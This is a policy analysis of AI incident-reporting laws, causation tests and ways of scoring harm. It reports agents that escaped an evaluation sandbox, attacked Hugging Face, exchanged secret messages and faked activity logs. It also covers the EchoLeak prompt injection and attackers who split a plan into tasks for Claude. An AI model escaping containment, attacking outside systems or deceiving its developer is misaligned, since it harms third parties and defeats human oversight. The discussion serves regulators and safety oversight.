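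A bill in the US Congress would require companies to report at least some AI incidents even if they caused no harm. Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act on 25 June 2026, and LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) lists it as H.R. 9477, referred to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. The Department of Commerce would decide which models are capable enough to be covered. Moran's press release, in Capitol Releases' *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, mentions reports on dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents. PYMNTS, citing Reuters, adds that reportable incidents would include a model trying to evade human oversight. Companies would have to report incidents within seven days of discovering them, and the department would have to inform Congress of the most serious threats within 48 hours.

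| Rule | Harm required | Causal test | Threshold | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **State laws: access to weights** | Death or bodily injury | Injury results from the access | One injury | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York and Illinois |
| **State laws: catastrophe** | Death, serious injury or property damage | Material contribution through a listed act | More than 50 people or $1 billion | Same |
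| **State laws: loss of control** | Death or bodily injury | Loss of control causes the injury | One injury | Same |
| **State laws: deception** | None | The model deceived its developer | Materially increased catastrophic risk | Same |
| **EU Article 73** | Harm to health, infrastructure, rights, property or the environment | Direct or indirect | One death or one serious harm | 2 to 15 days |
| **EU Article 55** | As in Article 73 | As in Article 73 | As in Article 73 | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code |
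| **H.R. 9477 (bill)** | None for some incidents | A designated model did it | A listed event, such as evading oversight | 7 days |

None of these rules is outcome-based. Even the EU's, which cover the widest range of harms, require a report only if an AI system contributed to the harm. The rules differ more on whether harm must occur before a report is due, and an event in the summer of 2026 showed how important that difference is.

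### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally stop them from hacking and had confined them to an environment without internet access. The agents got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, apparently to help themselves with the test. KQED reports that they took more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, cites an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and reports that about 1,200 agents found a shared message board and 700 joined the attack.

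Hugging Face discovered and stopped the intrusion without help from OpenAI. When it announced the breach on 16 July, it knew that an autonomous agent was responsible but not whose agent it was. OpenAI linked the attack to its own testing only days later and said so publicly on 21 July, although it has acknowledged noticing irregular activity as early as May. This delay is a problem for any rule that depends on a developer discovering what its own model has done. A rule addressed to victims, such as California's data breach notification law, avoids this problem because the victim can see the damage without knowing who caused it.

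Three of SB 53's four categories are easy to rule out. The first and third do not apply because nobody died or suffered a physical injury. The second does not apply because the damage was nowhere near $1 billion, although the agents appear to have met its causal test in two ways. The statute's list of dangerous conduct includes both cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and evading the developer's control.

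The remaining trigger is deception, which has three conditions. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, a commentary published by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), Arnold and Llerena (2026) examine these conditions and conclude that OpenAI was arguably not required to report.

The first condition is that the model used deceptive techniques against its developer. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, the agents might simply have used every means available to finish the task, and nobody outside the company knew whether they had tried to hide what they had done. In late August, METR found that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Faking logs looks much more like deception than breaking out of a test environment does.

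The second condition, that the deception occurred outside an evaluation designed to elicit it, was probably met. OpenAI designed the test to elicit hacking on set tasks in a controlled environment. As far as is known, OpenAI was not testing whether its agents would deceive it or attack a real company.

The third condition, that the behaviour demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk, is the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena doubt that it was met, because a breach with limited financial damage and no injuries is far less severe than mass casualties, and because almost any improvement in a model's abilities increases the risk somewhat. One could answer that the agents did two of the three things on the statute's list, at scale and on their own. The answer depends largely on whether "increased" means higher than before the incident or higher than people had believed. The breach gave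 people reason to think OpenAI's models were more dangerous than they had seemed, though it may not have made them any more dangerous.

On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Mission Local doesn't report which condition he thought was missing. His conclusion was defensible given what was public at the time, but METR published its findings about the logs more than two weeks later. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that SB 53 was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company, which is true but doesn't settle whether it covered this one.

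The changes made in 2025 probably decided whether OpenAI had to report the breach. Under the July 2025 version of SB 53, it would have had to report a loss of control that damaged money or property, and Hugging Face presumably spent money investigating and repairing the breach. That version's deception category had only two conditions, and based on METR's report, both appear to have been met. New York's original RAISE Act would have covered the breach even more easily, because nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face. H.R. 9477 might also have covered it if the Department of Commerce had already designated the models.

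State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would also have applied. Wiener was running for Congress when he said this and has an interest in the comparison, but OpenAI, which opposed SB 1047, has since called for a stronger SB 53.

A mandatory report might have added little in any case. Even if OpenAI discovered its role only on 21 July, California's deadline would have been 5 August, and the company had already announced the incident by then. Its announcement also contained more than SB 53 requires, which is the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it was associated with internal use of a model. A duty to report would be most useful when the developer would rather keep quiet and the victim hasn't noticed the incident.

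### Was the breach reportable in Europe?

Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that the breach was reportable under the AI Act but that similar incidents in future may not be. OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office, but this doesn't show that it had to, because a company may report as a precaution, especially once the story is public.

The Act's text doesn't make clear whether the breach had to be reported. Nobody died, and a platform for sharing AI models is not obviously critical infrastructure. The breach would therefore have to count as serious harm to property or as a violation of rights such as data protection. When KQED reported on the incident in July, it was still unclear whether the agents had taken any customer data. The words "directly or indirectly" make the causal link easier to establish, but they don't lower the threshold for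 serious harm.

It is easier to argue that a report is required under Measure 9.3 of the Code of Practice, which names cyberattacks. OpenAI has signed the Code. But the Code is meant to help companies comply with the Act, which defines four kinds of serious incident, and whether the Code can add a fifth is debatable. A developer that hasn't signed could reasonably argue that the Code can't expand the Act's definition.

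It is also unclear whether European law covers incidents that involve only unreleased models. The Hugging Face breach involved a released model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and a more powerful one that OpenAI had not released. If the law applies only when a released model is involved, it covered this breach partly by luck. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief on the state and EU rules, recommends extending mandatory reporting to incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.

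### Incidents that surfaced by other routes

The breach was one of several such incidents. Mission Local reports that Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their systems gained unauthorised access to other organisations, and that in September Reuters linked OpenAI to a May incident in which autonomous agents hijacked a German website. According to Mission Local, SB 53 covered none of these. GovAI also mentions agents that tried to insert malicious code into an open-source software project.

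Attacks on software and websites tend to fall outside the state laws for the same reason. They waste money and time but rarely injure anyone directly, and few cause close to $1 billion in damage. Corrupted code can spread into many other programs, so the eventual harm may be large, but by the time anyone could add it up, it would be too late to warn the people who use the code. The fourth category might apply in the meantime, but only if the agents also deceived their own developer, not just the people who run the website or software project.

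GovAI notes that the public learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, government testers, the companies that agents had broken into, and AI firms that chose to disclose them. None of these routes depends on a mandatory report. Developers may have reported other incidents confidentially under SB 53, but the public would not know, because the law exempts such reports from public records requests. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that analysed the bill, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying. The first official evidence should come in an anonymised summary that the Office of Emergency Services must produce from January 2027.

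SB 53 provides two other channels. Every three months, large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risks from using their models internally, including the risk of a model getting round oversight. A breach like the one at Hugging Face ought to affect such an assessment, though the summary need not describe it. Members of the public can also report incidents through the portal that developers use, on Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. Cal OES must review developers' incident reports but may choose whether to review those from the public.

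### Proposals for a wider trigger

Arnold and Llerena mainly criticize SB 53 for requiring a developer to know too much before it reports. The purpose of an investigation is often to find out whether a model deceived anyone or whether an incident shows increased risk. They would make the theft of a model and loss of control reportable even without harm. They would also keep deception and loss of control as sufficient, but no longer necessary, grounds for a report.

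Arnold and Llerena propose more generally that reporting should depend on which information is most likely to change a government's or the public's understanding of risk. This describes the purpose of a reporting system well, but it would make a poor trigger by itself. A developer would have to judge how surprising its own incident is, which is easier to dispute than whether someone was injured. NHTSA tried to keep such judgements out of its crash order. Arnold and Llerena would let an agency refine the categories as it learns more, which would help if the agency turned the general aim into a list of recognisable events, such as an agent reaching the internet from an environment meant to be closed.

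They would keep the burden down by requiring a rapid response only for a small number of severe incidents. For most events, a company could file a simple notice first and a fuller account after dealing with the problem, or put the details in a periodic report. They also want agencies to have investigative powers, since no form can cover every question. In the Hugging Face case, for example, outsiders wanted to know how secure the test environment was, what instructions the agents had, and how long OpenAI took to notice.

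Two of the seven recommendations in GovAI's brief directly concern the trigger for reporting. One extends reporting to near misses, and the other covers training, evaluation and internal use. The rest deal mostly with what happens after a report. Independent investigators would examine serious incidents, and developers would have to preserve specified data and plan and carry out fixes. A safe harbour would encourage early and candid reports. GovAI also wants more reliable ways of tracing an agent to whoever runs it, which would make a causal test easier to apply. Hugging Face knew on 16 July that an AI agent had attacked it, and with better attribution it might have learned whose agent it was five days sooner.

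This incident makes a strong case for independent investigation. METR and Redwood Research, another research group, could study the breach only because OpenAI let them. They agreed to examine only 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, and not to assess how well the company's safeguards had worked. A wider reporting trigger would not have solved this problem, because a developer can file a report on time and still control what anyone else finds out.

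### The case for keeping the law narrow

Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* defends SB 53 as a first step that leaves companies room to experiment and bases rules on demonstrated risks. It also warns that reporting duties can become routine paperwork that obscures the real dangers. Its main example is the quarterly summaries, which developers must send even when nothing has changed. The FDA had this problem with drug trial reports.

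The worry is reasonable, but some people in a drug trial would fall ill even without the drug. There is no comparable background rate of AI agents leaving a closed test environment and entering another company's servers. A regulator could read every report of such an escape and learn something from most of them, at least while they remain uncommon.

The Reason Foundation's argument that rules should follow demonstrated risks also depends on someone learning of those demonstrations. The foundation expects incident reports to give legislators the information they need to improve the law, but a trigger that misses the clearest demonstration so far can't provide it. The argument still counts against a vague trigger or large penalties for late paperwork, because companies would respond to either by reporting everything.

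Reason is also concerned about the computing threshold used to determine who has to report. It notes that algorithmic efficiency often doubles every 16 months. At that rate, after four years a developer could build an equally capable model with an eighth of the computing, or about 1.25 × 10²⁵ operations, and fall outside a law that starts at 10²⁶. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to these definitions every year, but only the legislature can make them.

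A federal law might settle some of these questions before the states do. California and New York let a developer meet their reporting rules by following a federal standard that state agencies have designated as substantially equivalent or stricter. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, Illinois has a similar provision but would also require the federal standard to include independent audits. If Congress passed H.R. 9477 with its seven-day deadline, California could easily accept it in place of its own 15-day rule. New York would have to decide whether the bill's coverage of more events makes up for a deadline more than twice as long as the state's.

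## Deciding whether an AI system caused the harm

The American and European reporting laws depend on a link between an AI system and the harm, but they contain little guidance on how to establish one. The developer has to decide first whether the link exists, often within days, and a regulator or court may decide again later. Each can use several tests, which require different evidence and sometimes lead to opposite conclusions about the same event.

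### But-for, contribution and reasonable likelihood

The but-for test requires investigators to work out what would have happened without the AI system, which nobody can observe. With software, they can sometimes rerun the same agent with one action removed. With a drug, they compare treated patients with untreated ones. For a single death or outage, they usually have to rely on expert opinion. In the hospital example, the developer held the agent's software and the hospital held the worn-out disk controller, so neither could have applied the test alone.

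Courts sometimes use a material contribution test when they can't establish what would have happened without the defendant's conduct. The standard example is *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw*, a 1956 House of Lords case. A steelworker fell ill after breathing silica dust for years. Some of the dust came from machines whose extraction equipment his employer had failed to maintain, and the rest was unavoidable at the time. He couldn't show that he would have stayed healthy with only the unavoidable dust, but he won because the employer's share was more than negligible. Investigators applying this test to an AI agent have to trace a chain of events from its actions to the harm, but they don't have to work out what would have happened without those actions.

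Legislators can attach a "reasonably likely" standard of proof, as in the EU's Article 73, to either test. The evidence then only has to make the link plausible, by showing that the agent was active, that it did something that could cause this sort of damage, and that no other explanation is clearly better. A technician at the hospital could have reached that conclusion by 3 a.m., after seeing the agent's login.

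| | Evidence needed | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| **But-for** | A reliable account of what would have happened without the system | The developer (model version, settings), the victim (state of equipment or health) |
| **Material contribution** | A chain of recorded actions leading to the harm | The developer or the company using the agent |
| **Reasonable likelihood of either** | Timing, a known way for the system to cause such harm, no better explanation | Whoever notices first, often the victim |

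### Evidence that outsiders lack

According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, full activity logs contain everything the model received, including web pages and emails, and everything it produced, including its written reasoning. System documentation includes records of changes, which can show whether a problem began with an update. Developers and the companies that deploy agents hold most of this information. Users may be the only ones who know which accounts and permissions they gave the agent.

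EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows how little an outsider can establish about why an AI system failed. Researchers found that an email containing hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data without the user doing anything, and Microsoft fixed the problem after they reported it. The public notices describe what happened, but not whether Copilot mistook the hidden text for a user's request or recognised it as suspicious and complied anyway. The two faults would need different repairs.

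Developers also delete logs after a set period. In 2025, according to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Both Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers contracts under which they stored nothing. The hospital's investigators took six weeks to reach their conclusion about the disk. Under a 30-day policy, the developer would have deleted the logs by then unless someone had asked it to preserve them.

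Even a company with all the evidence may not find the cause. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. The company could only suggest that several changes, which had each looked beneficial on their own, "may have played a part" in combination. An agent's written reasoning can help, but it does not always accurately reflect how the model reached its decision.

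Sometimes investigators don't know which model was involved or who was running it. Hugging Face didn't know either for several days after its breach. If an attacker runs a downloadable model on a private computer, the developer never receives any logs, and the attacker is unlikely to share them. Even a presence test then fails, because investigators may not be able to tell whether an AI system or a person carried out the attack.

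### Two agents that could each have done the damage alone

Suppose a hospital uses two AI maintenance agents from different companies. Each misreads an instruction and sends a command to delete the only backup of the patient records. The commands arrive at the same time, and either one alone would have deleted the backup.

| Agent A's command | Agent B's command | Backup lost? |
|---|---|---|
| Sent | Sent | Yes (what happened) |
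| Not sent | Sent | Yes |
| Sent | Not sent | Yes |
| Not sent | Not sent | No |

A is a but-for cause of the loss only if the loss would not have happened without A's command. B would still have deleted the backup, so A is not a but-for cause. B is not one either, for the same reason. Under this test, neither agent caused the loss, even though it would not have happened if both had done nothing. If the two companies must report only losses that their agents caused in the but-for sense, neither has to report this one to the regulator.

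Causation is harder to establish when many agents are involved. Roughly 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, and removing any one of them would probably have made little difference. OpenAI was running all of them, so a regulator could apply the but-for test to the company instead of to each agent. A regulator can't do this when the agents belong to different companies.

In the 1980s, the legal scholar Richard Wright set out a better test, called NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set"). Under this test, an action is a cause if it belongs to some set of conditions that was enough to produce the harm but would not have been enough without that action. A's command and a working server were together enough to destroy the backup, and the server alone was not, so A's command is a cause. B's command is a cause for the same reason.

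Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, turn a closely related idea into a calculation for groups of AI agents. Their software looks for the smallest set of actions, X, whose removal would have prevented the harm. It may hold another set of events, W, fixed as they actually happened. Each agent with an action in X then receives a degree of responsibility:

ρ = 1 / (number of actions in X + number of events in W)

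If an agent appears in several such sets, it receives the highest of its resulting scores. For the lost backup, X contains both commands and W is empty, so each agent scores ½. If the deletion had required both commands, removing either would have prevented it, and each agent would score 1. The scores would then add up to 2, so a court could not use them directly to divide damages.

The order of events also matters. If B's command arrives two minutes after A's, there is nothing left to delete. A did all the damage, but under the but-for test A still doesn't count as a cause, because B would have deleted the backup two minutes later. Audita handles this by first discarding any command whose effect never reached the outcome, which requires information about the server as well as the messages. Du and Chen include pairs of incidents with identical messages, where the second command took effect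 in only one. Anyone who reads only the messages has to give the same answer for both incidents, and will get one wrong.

### How well software can assign responsibility

Du and Chen tested Audita on two sets of failures. In the first, a team of language models solved school arithmetic problems. One model planned the work, three solved the problem, one combined the answers and one checked the result. Du and Chen deliberately introduced errors and measured the distance between the responsibility each method assigned and the correct values. A language model that read the log and picked a culprit had an error of 0.589. The best competing method, which used Shapley values (a formula from game theory for dividing a joint result among contributors), had an error of 0.223. A version of Audita without access to the correct answers to the arithmetic problems had an error of 0.159.

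In 138 of the 145 failures, responsibility belonged jointly to a model that made the mistake and the model that combined the answers, which had a duty to combine them correctly. Any method that names a single culprit gets such cases wrong. But the result depends heavily on the duties Du and Chen assigned. When they changed the standard of duty but not the causal facts, who was found culpable changed in about 70% of cases.

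For the second test, the researchers built CulpaBench, a benchmark of more than 1,000 simulated robot accidents based on patterns in 42 public accident records. The table shows the average error on two types of accident.

| | Two sufficient causes | Someone failed to act |
|---|---|---|
| Audita | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Language model reading the whole log | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Removing one action at a time | 1.000 | 0.500 |
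| Shapley values | 0.833 | 0.667 |

Removing one action at a time is essentially the but-for test in software, and it fails completely when two causes were each sufficient to produce the harm. Du and Chen showed the language models 300 accidents for which nobody was responsible, and the models named a culprit every time, even though the prompt offered "NONE" as an answer. Audita named nobody in these cases. A regulator that used a language model to sort incident reports would need to watch for false blame.

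Audita's perfect scores mainly show that the software does what its designers intended, because the benchmark's correct answers rest on the same theory of causation that Audita applies. All the accidents in the benchmark were simulated. The method works by rerunning events, which outside investigators usually can't do. On 184 recorded failures from another benchmark, where Audita had only the logs, it identified the right agent 41% of the time, while language models did so 41% to 51% of the time.

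The calculation also slows down quickly as candidate causes are added. Audita can handle about eight in one second, and each additional one doubles the time. At that rate, 30 candidates would take about 48 days, and an exact answer for 700 agents would be infeasible.

A malicious agent can also exploit the but-for test. It can wait to do damage until an innocent agent sends a routine message, so that the damage would not have happened without it. Du and Chen simulated 600 attacks of this general kind, and in every one the innocent agent became a genuine cause of the harm. Audita never found the innocent agent culpable, because it had broken no duty. A rule that penalises companies for causation alone would leave them exposed to this trick.

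### Harm that arises only from interaction

Sometimes every system works as designed and the harm comes from how they interact. Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, criticise the European Commission's draft guidelines on Article 73 for assuming that a single system and a single event cause each incident. One of their examples is the German fuel market, where pricing algorithms reacted to one another and prices rose without any explicit agreement. Another is the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when automated trading programs triggered one another's sales and shares lost nearly a trillion dollars in value within minutes.

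In such cases, the but-for test can identify too many causes or too few. If two filling stations' algorithms are pushing each other's prices up, switching off either would stop the rise, so both count as causes even though neither malfunctioned. With 200 stations, switching off any one would change almost nothing, so none counts as a cause. The Act's phrase "directly or indirectly" could cover such links, but a rise in fuel prices would still have to count as one of its listed harms. A larger difficulty is that each company sees only its own algorithm, so someone with data from the whole market would have to notice the pattern.

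Attackers can create the same difficulty on purpose. Fernández Ashman and colleagues point to a cyberattack that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which the attackers split their plan into harmless-looking tasks for Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Investigators who read the log of only one task would find little to report, and they would have to connect the tasks to see the attack.

### A chatbot's share in one person's crisis

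Courts in the United States are considering whether chatbots contributed to the deaths of two teenagers, in 2024 and 2025. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) mentions both cases. The teenagers had formed intense emotional attachments to chatbots and told them about suicidal thoughts, and their families are suing the companies. Investigators can't observe what would have happened without the chatbot, but they can read the conversations, if the company still has them, and ask family, friends and doctors what else was happening. A crisis may build up over many months, so a log covering only the last 30 days could leave out most of it.

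Statistics can show that a chatbot does harm without showing whom it harmed. Suppose that 10 in every 100,000 people who don't use a chatbot have a severe crisis in a given year, compared with 12 in every 100,000 similar people who do. The chatbot then accounts for two of the 12 crises. Without further evidence, the chance that it caused any particular crisis is about 17%. A court that requires each claim to be more likely true than not would reject all 12, although two are justified. The statistics alone would satisfy the court only if the chatbot more than doubled the rate.

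Comparing rates of harm with and without a chatbot can be misleading. People already in distress may be more likely to use a chatbot, which would make it look more dangerous than it is. A chatbot might also help some users through a crisis while causing one in others, so the overall rate would understate the harm it causes. For a single case, the material contribution test is more practical, because a conversation in which a chatbot encourages someone's harmful plan is evidence of contribution even if nobody can say what would have happened without it.

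### How people assign causation

Juries, journalists and company staff often judge causes by intuition. Carro and Lagnado studied these intuitions in five online experiments with participants from the UK and the US. Participants read about a user, an AI system and a theft from hacked bank accounts, then rated from 0 to 100 how much each party had caused the loss. The first experiment had 50 participants and each later one had about 160. The table gives average ratings from the first three experiments.

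| Scenario | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
| User asks for money, AI decides to hack (first experiment) | 42 | 80 |
| User orders the AI to hack | 82 | 62 |
| User asks for money, AI decides to hack (repeated) | 51 | 80 |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 48 | 78 |
| AI orders a human to hack | 84 | 56 |
| AI asks for money, human decides to hack | 93 | 27 |

When the AI chose the hacking, participants considered it the main cause. When one party ordered the other to hack, they rated the human as more of a cause, whether the human gave the order or carried it out. They were not simply applying the but-for test, because they rated a user who ordered the hacking 20 points higher as a cause than the AI that carried it out, even though they thought the loss was about as likely without the user (24 out of 100) as without the AI (22). Carro and Lagnado attribute such gaps largely to intention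 and autonomy, which a lawyer would normally discuss under fault.

The way an incident is described also affects how people judge its causes. In the fourth experiment, the story included a developer that had skipped safety tests or ignored their results. Participants rated the developer as highly causal and lowered their ratings of the user, but hardly changed their view of the AI. In the fifth, the story described the AI as a language model directing a separate tool. When the AI chose the hacking, the user's rating was 25, compared with 51 when the story presented the AI as one system, even though the user did the same thing in both versions.

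These were short invented stories about one kind of crime, and they spelled out what each party had done. Jurors who hear weeks of disputed evidence may judge differently. Still, a developer often writes the first account of an incident, and it can choose to describe the AI system as an independent agent or as a tool that followed a user's instructions. If a trigger depends on someone's impression of the cause, that choice could affect whether the trigger is met.

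### Drug trials and the demand for evidence of a cause

American drug regulation shows what can happen when an agency strengthens a causal test to get fewer and better reports. The FDA's older rule already limited urgent reports from trials to events with a "reasonable possibility" of a link to the drug. Many companies read this loosely and reported serious events that probably came from the patient's illness. In 2010, the FDA defined the phrase as evidence that suggests a causal relationship, and gave three examples:

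1. A single case is enough if the event is rare and strongly associated with drugs, such as certain severe skin reactions.
2. One or more cases may be enough if the event is not usually linked to drugs but is uncommon among the people in the trial, such as a torn tendon.
3. If the event is common among such patients, the company needs a comparison showing that it happens more often with the drug than without it.

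The new definition did not solve the problem. In 2016, reviewers from the FDA's cancer-drug office published an audit of 160 urgent reports and judged only 22, or 14%, to be informative. Cancer patients are often very ill, so the share of informative reports may be higher in other fields. Companies probably report whenever they are in doubt, whatever the rule's wording, because they risk little by filing an unnecessary report but can get into serious trouble for missing a necessary one.

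The FDA's three examples would apply fairly well to AI. One case of an agent copying its own weights to an outside server would be enough evidence of causation, because this rarely has an innocent explanation. For distress among chatbot users, a company could make the required comparison by giving a new model to a random portion of its users, but outsiders would need the company's data to do so.

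### Automated vehicles and the presence test

NHTSA's crash order relies mainly on the much weaker presence test, with a window of 30 seconds before the crash. NHTSA explains that this period allows for the handover between car and driver, and for confusion about which is in control. A system that switches off ten seconds before a crash may well have contributed to it. Under the order, a failed attempt to switch the system on also counts. NHTSA requires a report even if the company learned of the crash only from a news story or a lawsuit.

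NHTSA issued the current version of the order in April 2025. It took effect that June and runs until April 2028. In May 2026, NHTSA kept the terms unchanged and said it was planning to make the order a permanent regulation. It expects about 3,704 crash reports a year for partial driver assistance and 5,425 for automated driving. Of the automated-driving reports, 2,810 would involve crashes serious enough for the five-day deadline, and companies could file the rest monthly. NHTSA says the driver-assistance figure matches what it has received so far. Those reports have informed numerous investigations, so the weak test seems to serve its main purpose of finding crashes worth investigating.

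The reports can't show which company's cars are safer, or whether automated cars are safer than human drivers. NHTSA warns on its data page, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, that companies don't have to state how many vehicles they have or how far they drive. Suppose one company has 100 crashes in 50 million miles and another has 20 in 2 million. The second crashes five times as often per mile, but the reports would show only that it had fewer crashes. NHTSA declined to add mileage to the order because it wants early warning of defects, not a way to compare safety records. It can still ask for mileage during an investigation.

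The presence test also depends on the company finding out that the system was on. Fully automated cars usually record and transmit a lot of data, but many cars with partial driver assistance don't. Those cars also generally belong to private owners, so the manufacturer may hear about a crash only if the owner complains and mentions the system. NHTSA warns that a manufacturer with better data may report more crashes simply because it learns of more. Developers of AI agents would face the same problem, and the developer with the best monitoring could appear to have the most dangerous agents.

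### Noise, delay and silence

Each test involves a tradeoff for the agency. Suppose, for example, that AI agents are running during 1,000 hospital outages a year and contribute to 50 of them.

| Test | Reports | Outages involving an agent's contribution | Share of useful reports | Missed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | 1,000 | 50 | 5% | 0 | Hours |
| Reasonable likelihood of contribution | 150 | 40 | 27% | 10 | Days |
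| But-for, more likely than not | 25 | 20 | 80% | 30 | Months |

With the presence test, the agency has to read 950 irrelevant reports to find 50 useful ones. Companies would spend 2,000 hours writing all 1,000 reports if each took two hours, which is NHTSA's estimate for a crash report. With the but-for test, most of the reports are useful, but the agency receives them months late and never hears about 30 of the outages.

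The cases missed under a strict test are unlikely to be a random sample. A company with incomplete logs, or one that never looked into an outage, would find it hard to show that its agent was a cause and would have nothing to report. Companies can therefore benefit from keeping poor records. If someone deletes part of the record, Du and Chen's software, Audita, reports a wider range of possible responsibility instead of clearing the agent. A regulator could apply the same principle without the software by refusing to treat a missing log as evidence that the agent was not involved.

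The agency could also keep the presence test and collect the equivalent of mileage, such as the hours the agents ran. It could then compare outage rates with and without agents instead of diagnosing each case. Suppose similar hospitals without agents had 950 outages over the same number of hours. The difference of 50 is the correct number of outages caused by the agents, but if outages occur independently, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 44. The agency would need a little over three years of data before the gap reached twice the typical chance difference for that period.

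## Measuring harms that have no common unit

A regulator can compare outages at different hospitals by how many hours they last. Similarly, total spending works as a single indicator partly because all its parts are sums of money. An outcome-based trigger for AI harm in general would have to cover deaths, distress, rights violations and agents that escape their developers' control, as well as outages. These harms have no common unit, so whoever writes the trigger has to decide how much of one harm is as bad as a given amount of another. That decision can determine which incidents a regulator learns about.

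### Scores that give an order but no distances

Nobody trades wrongful arrests or months of distress, so they have no market prices that would let us add them up in dollars, as we can with bread and steel. The harms also differ in kind. Officials can count deaths, but distress comes in degrees, and many people recover from it. A violation of someone's rights can be serious even if the victim never finds out, as when a hiring algorithm unlawfully rejects an applicant. Loss of control over an AI system may injure nobody at first and matters mostly because of what the system could do next, so rating its severity requires a forecast.

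Many schemes rate each kind of harm on a scale, often from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). These scales are ordinal, which means that level 4 is worse than level 3 but the numbers don't show by how much. Levels 3, 4 and 5 might stand for one death, 20 deaths and 5,000 deaths. Relabelling them 3, 60 and 15,000, in proportion to the deaths, would keep the order but change sums and averages of the scores.

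### Combining four scores

Suppose a regulator scores physical injury, distress, rights violations and property damage from 1 to 5. Incident A scores 3 in every category. Incident B scores 4 for injury and 1 for everything else. The regulator then values level 3 at $1 million, level 4 at $100 million and level 1 at almost nothing. All these figures are invented.

| Rule | Incident A (3, 3, 3, 3) | Incident B (4, 1, 1, 1) | Fires for |
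|---|---|---|---|
| Worst score of at least 4 | 3 | 4 | B only |
| Sum of at least 10 | 12 | 7 | A only |
| Cost of at least $50 million | $4 million | About $100 million | B only |
| One score of 4 or three scores of 3 | Four 3s | One 4 | Both |
| Separate thresholds: 4 for injury or property, 3 for distress or rights | Meets two | Meets one | Both |

A rule based on the worst score treats incident A as no worse than an incident that scores 3 on only one scale. A sum gives every step on every scale the same weight and depends on how finely the regulator divides the categories. If the regulator split distress into anxiety and emotional dependence and gave each the old distress score, A's total would rise from 12 to 15 and B's from 7 to 8, although nobody had suffered more harm.

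On the money scale, incident B (one level-4 harm) is 25 times as bad as incident A (four level-3 harms), but only because of the prices assigned to each level. A would be worse if a level-4 harm were priced at less than four times a level-3 harm, for example at $3 million instead of $100 million. A regulator may find it hard to defend a price of $100 million, but to rank these two incidents it only has to decide whether one level-4 harm is worse than four level-3 harms.

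The rule that fires for one 4 or three 3s doesn't require measuring the distances between scores. But like the worst-score rule and the sum, it depends on a 3 for distress being roughly as bad as a 3 for property damage.

Most AI laws set a separate threshold for each kind of harm, which avoids having to add different harms together. California's definition of a catastrophic risk starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage. An incident that killed 40 people and destroyed $900 million worth of property would meet neither condition, though few people would call it less serious than one that destroyed $1.1 billion worth and hurt nobody. If the two limits are meant to be equally serious, the drafter has still implicitly valued each death or serious injury at about $20 million.

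### Converting harm into healthy years or money

Health economists often convert illness and death into healthy life years. A year in full health counts as 1, and a year with an illness counts as less. Suppose a chatbot causes distress that lowers the quality of life of 100,000 people by a tenth for three months. Together they lose 2,500 healthy years, as many as if 50 people had died with 50 healthy years each ahead of them. If the drop is a fiftieth instead, the loss is 500 years, or ten deaths. Nobody can measure distress precisely enough to choose confidently between these two figures. It is also unclear how the method would count a violation of rights that leaves the victim healthy, or an escaped AI agent that hasn't yet done anything.

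Money can in principle measure every kind of harm, but this requires a source of prices. One possible source is companies' financial reports. American securities law requires listed companies to disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, so harm to outsiders belongs in these reports only if it could also harm the company. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the filings that the companies involved had made before and after them. The filings mentioned the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as malfunctions, errors and security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation or damage to the news media.

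In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and changes to Google's search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60 to 80%. Filings by Alphabet, Google's parent company, covered the first type of risk but not the second. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that companies report a harm in their filings when someone can make them pay for it. They couldn't observe the costs, so some companies may have left out expensive risks. Still, a regulator that priced harms using lawsuits, fines and lost revenue would probably value harm to the public at close to zero.

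### Eight criteria and ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues ran into the problem of combining scores when they tested their scheme for sorting AI incidents. The scheme has three possible results. "Escalate" means that an incident calls for international coordination, "alert" that governments should share information or offer support, and "discard" that no international response is needed. The team began with 27 possible considerations and kept eight criteria, which an assessor applies in order:

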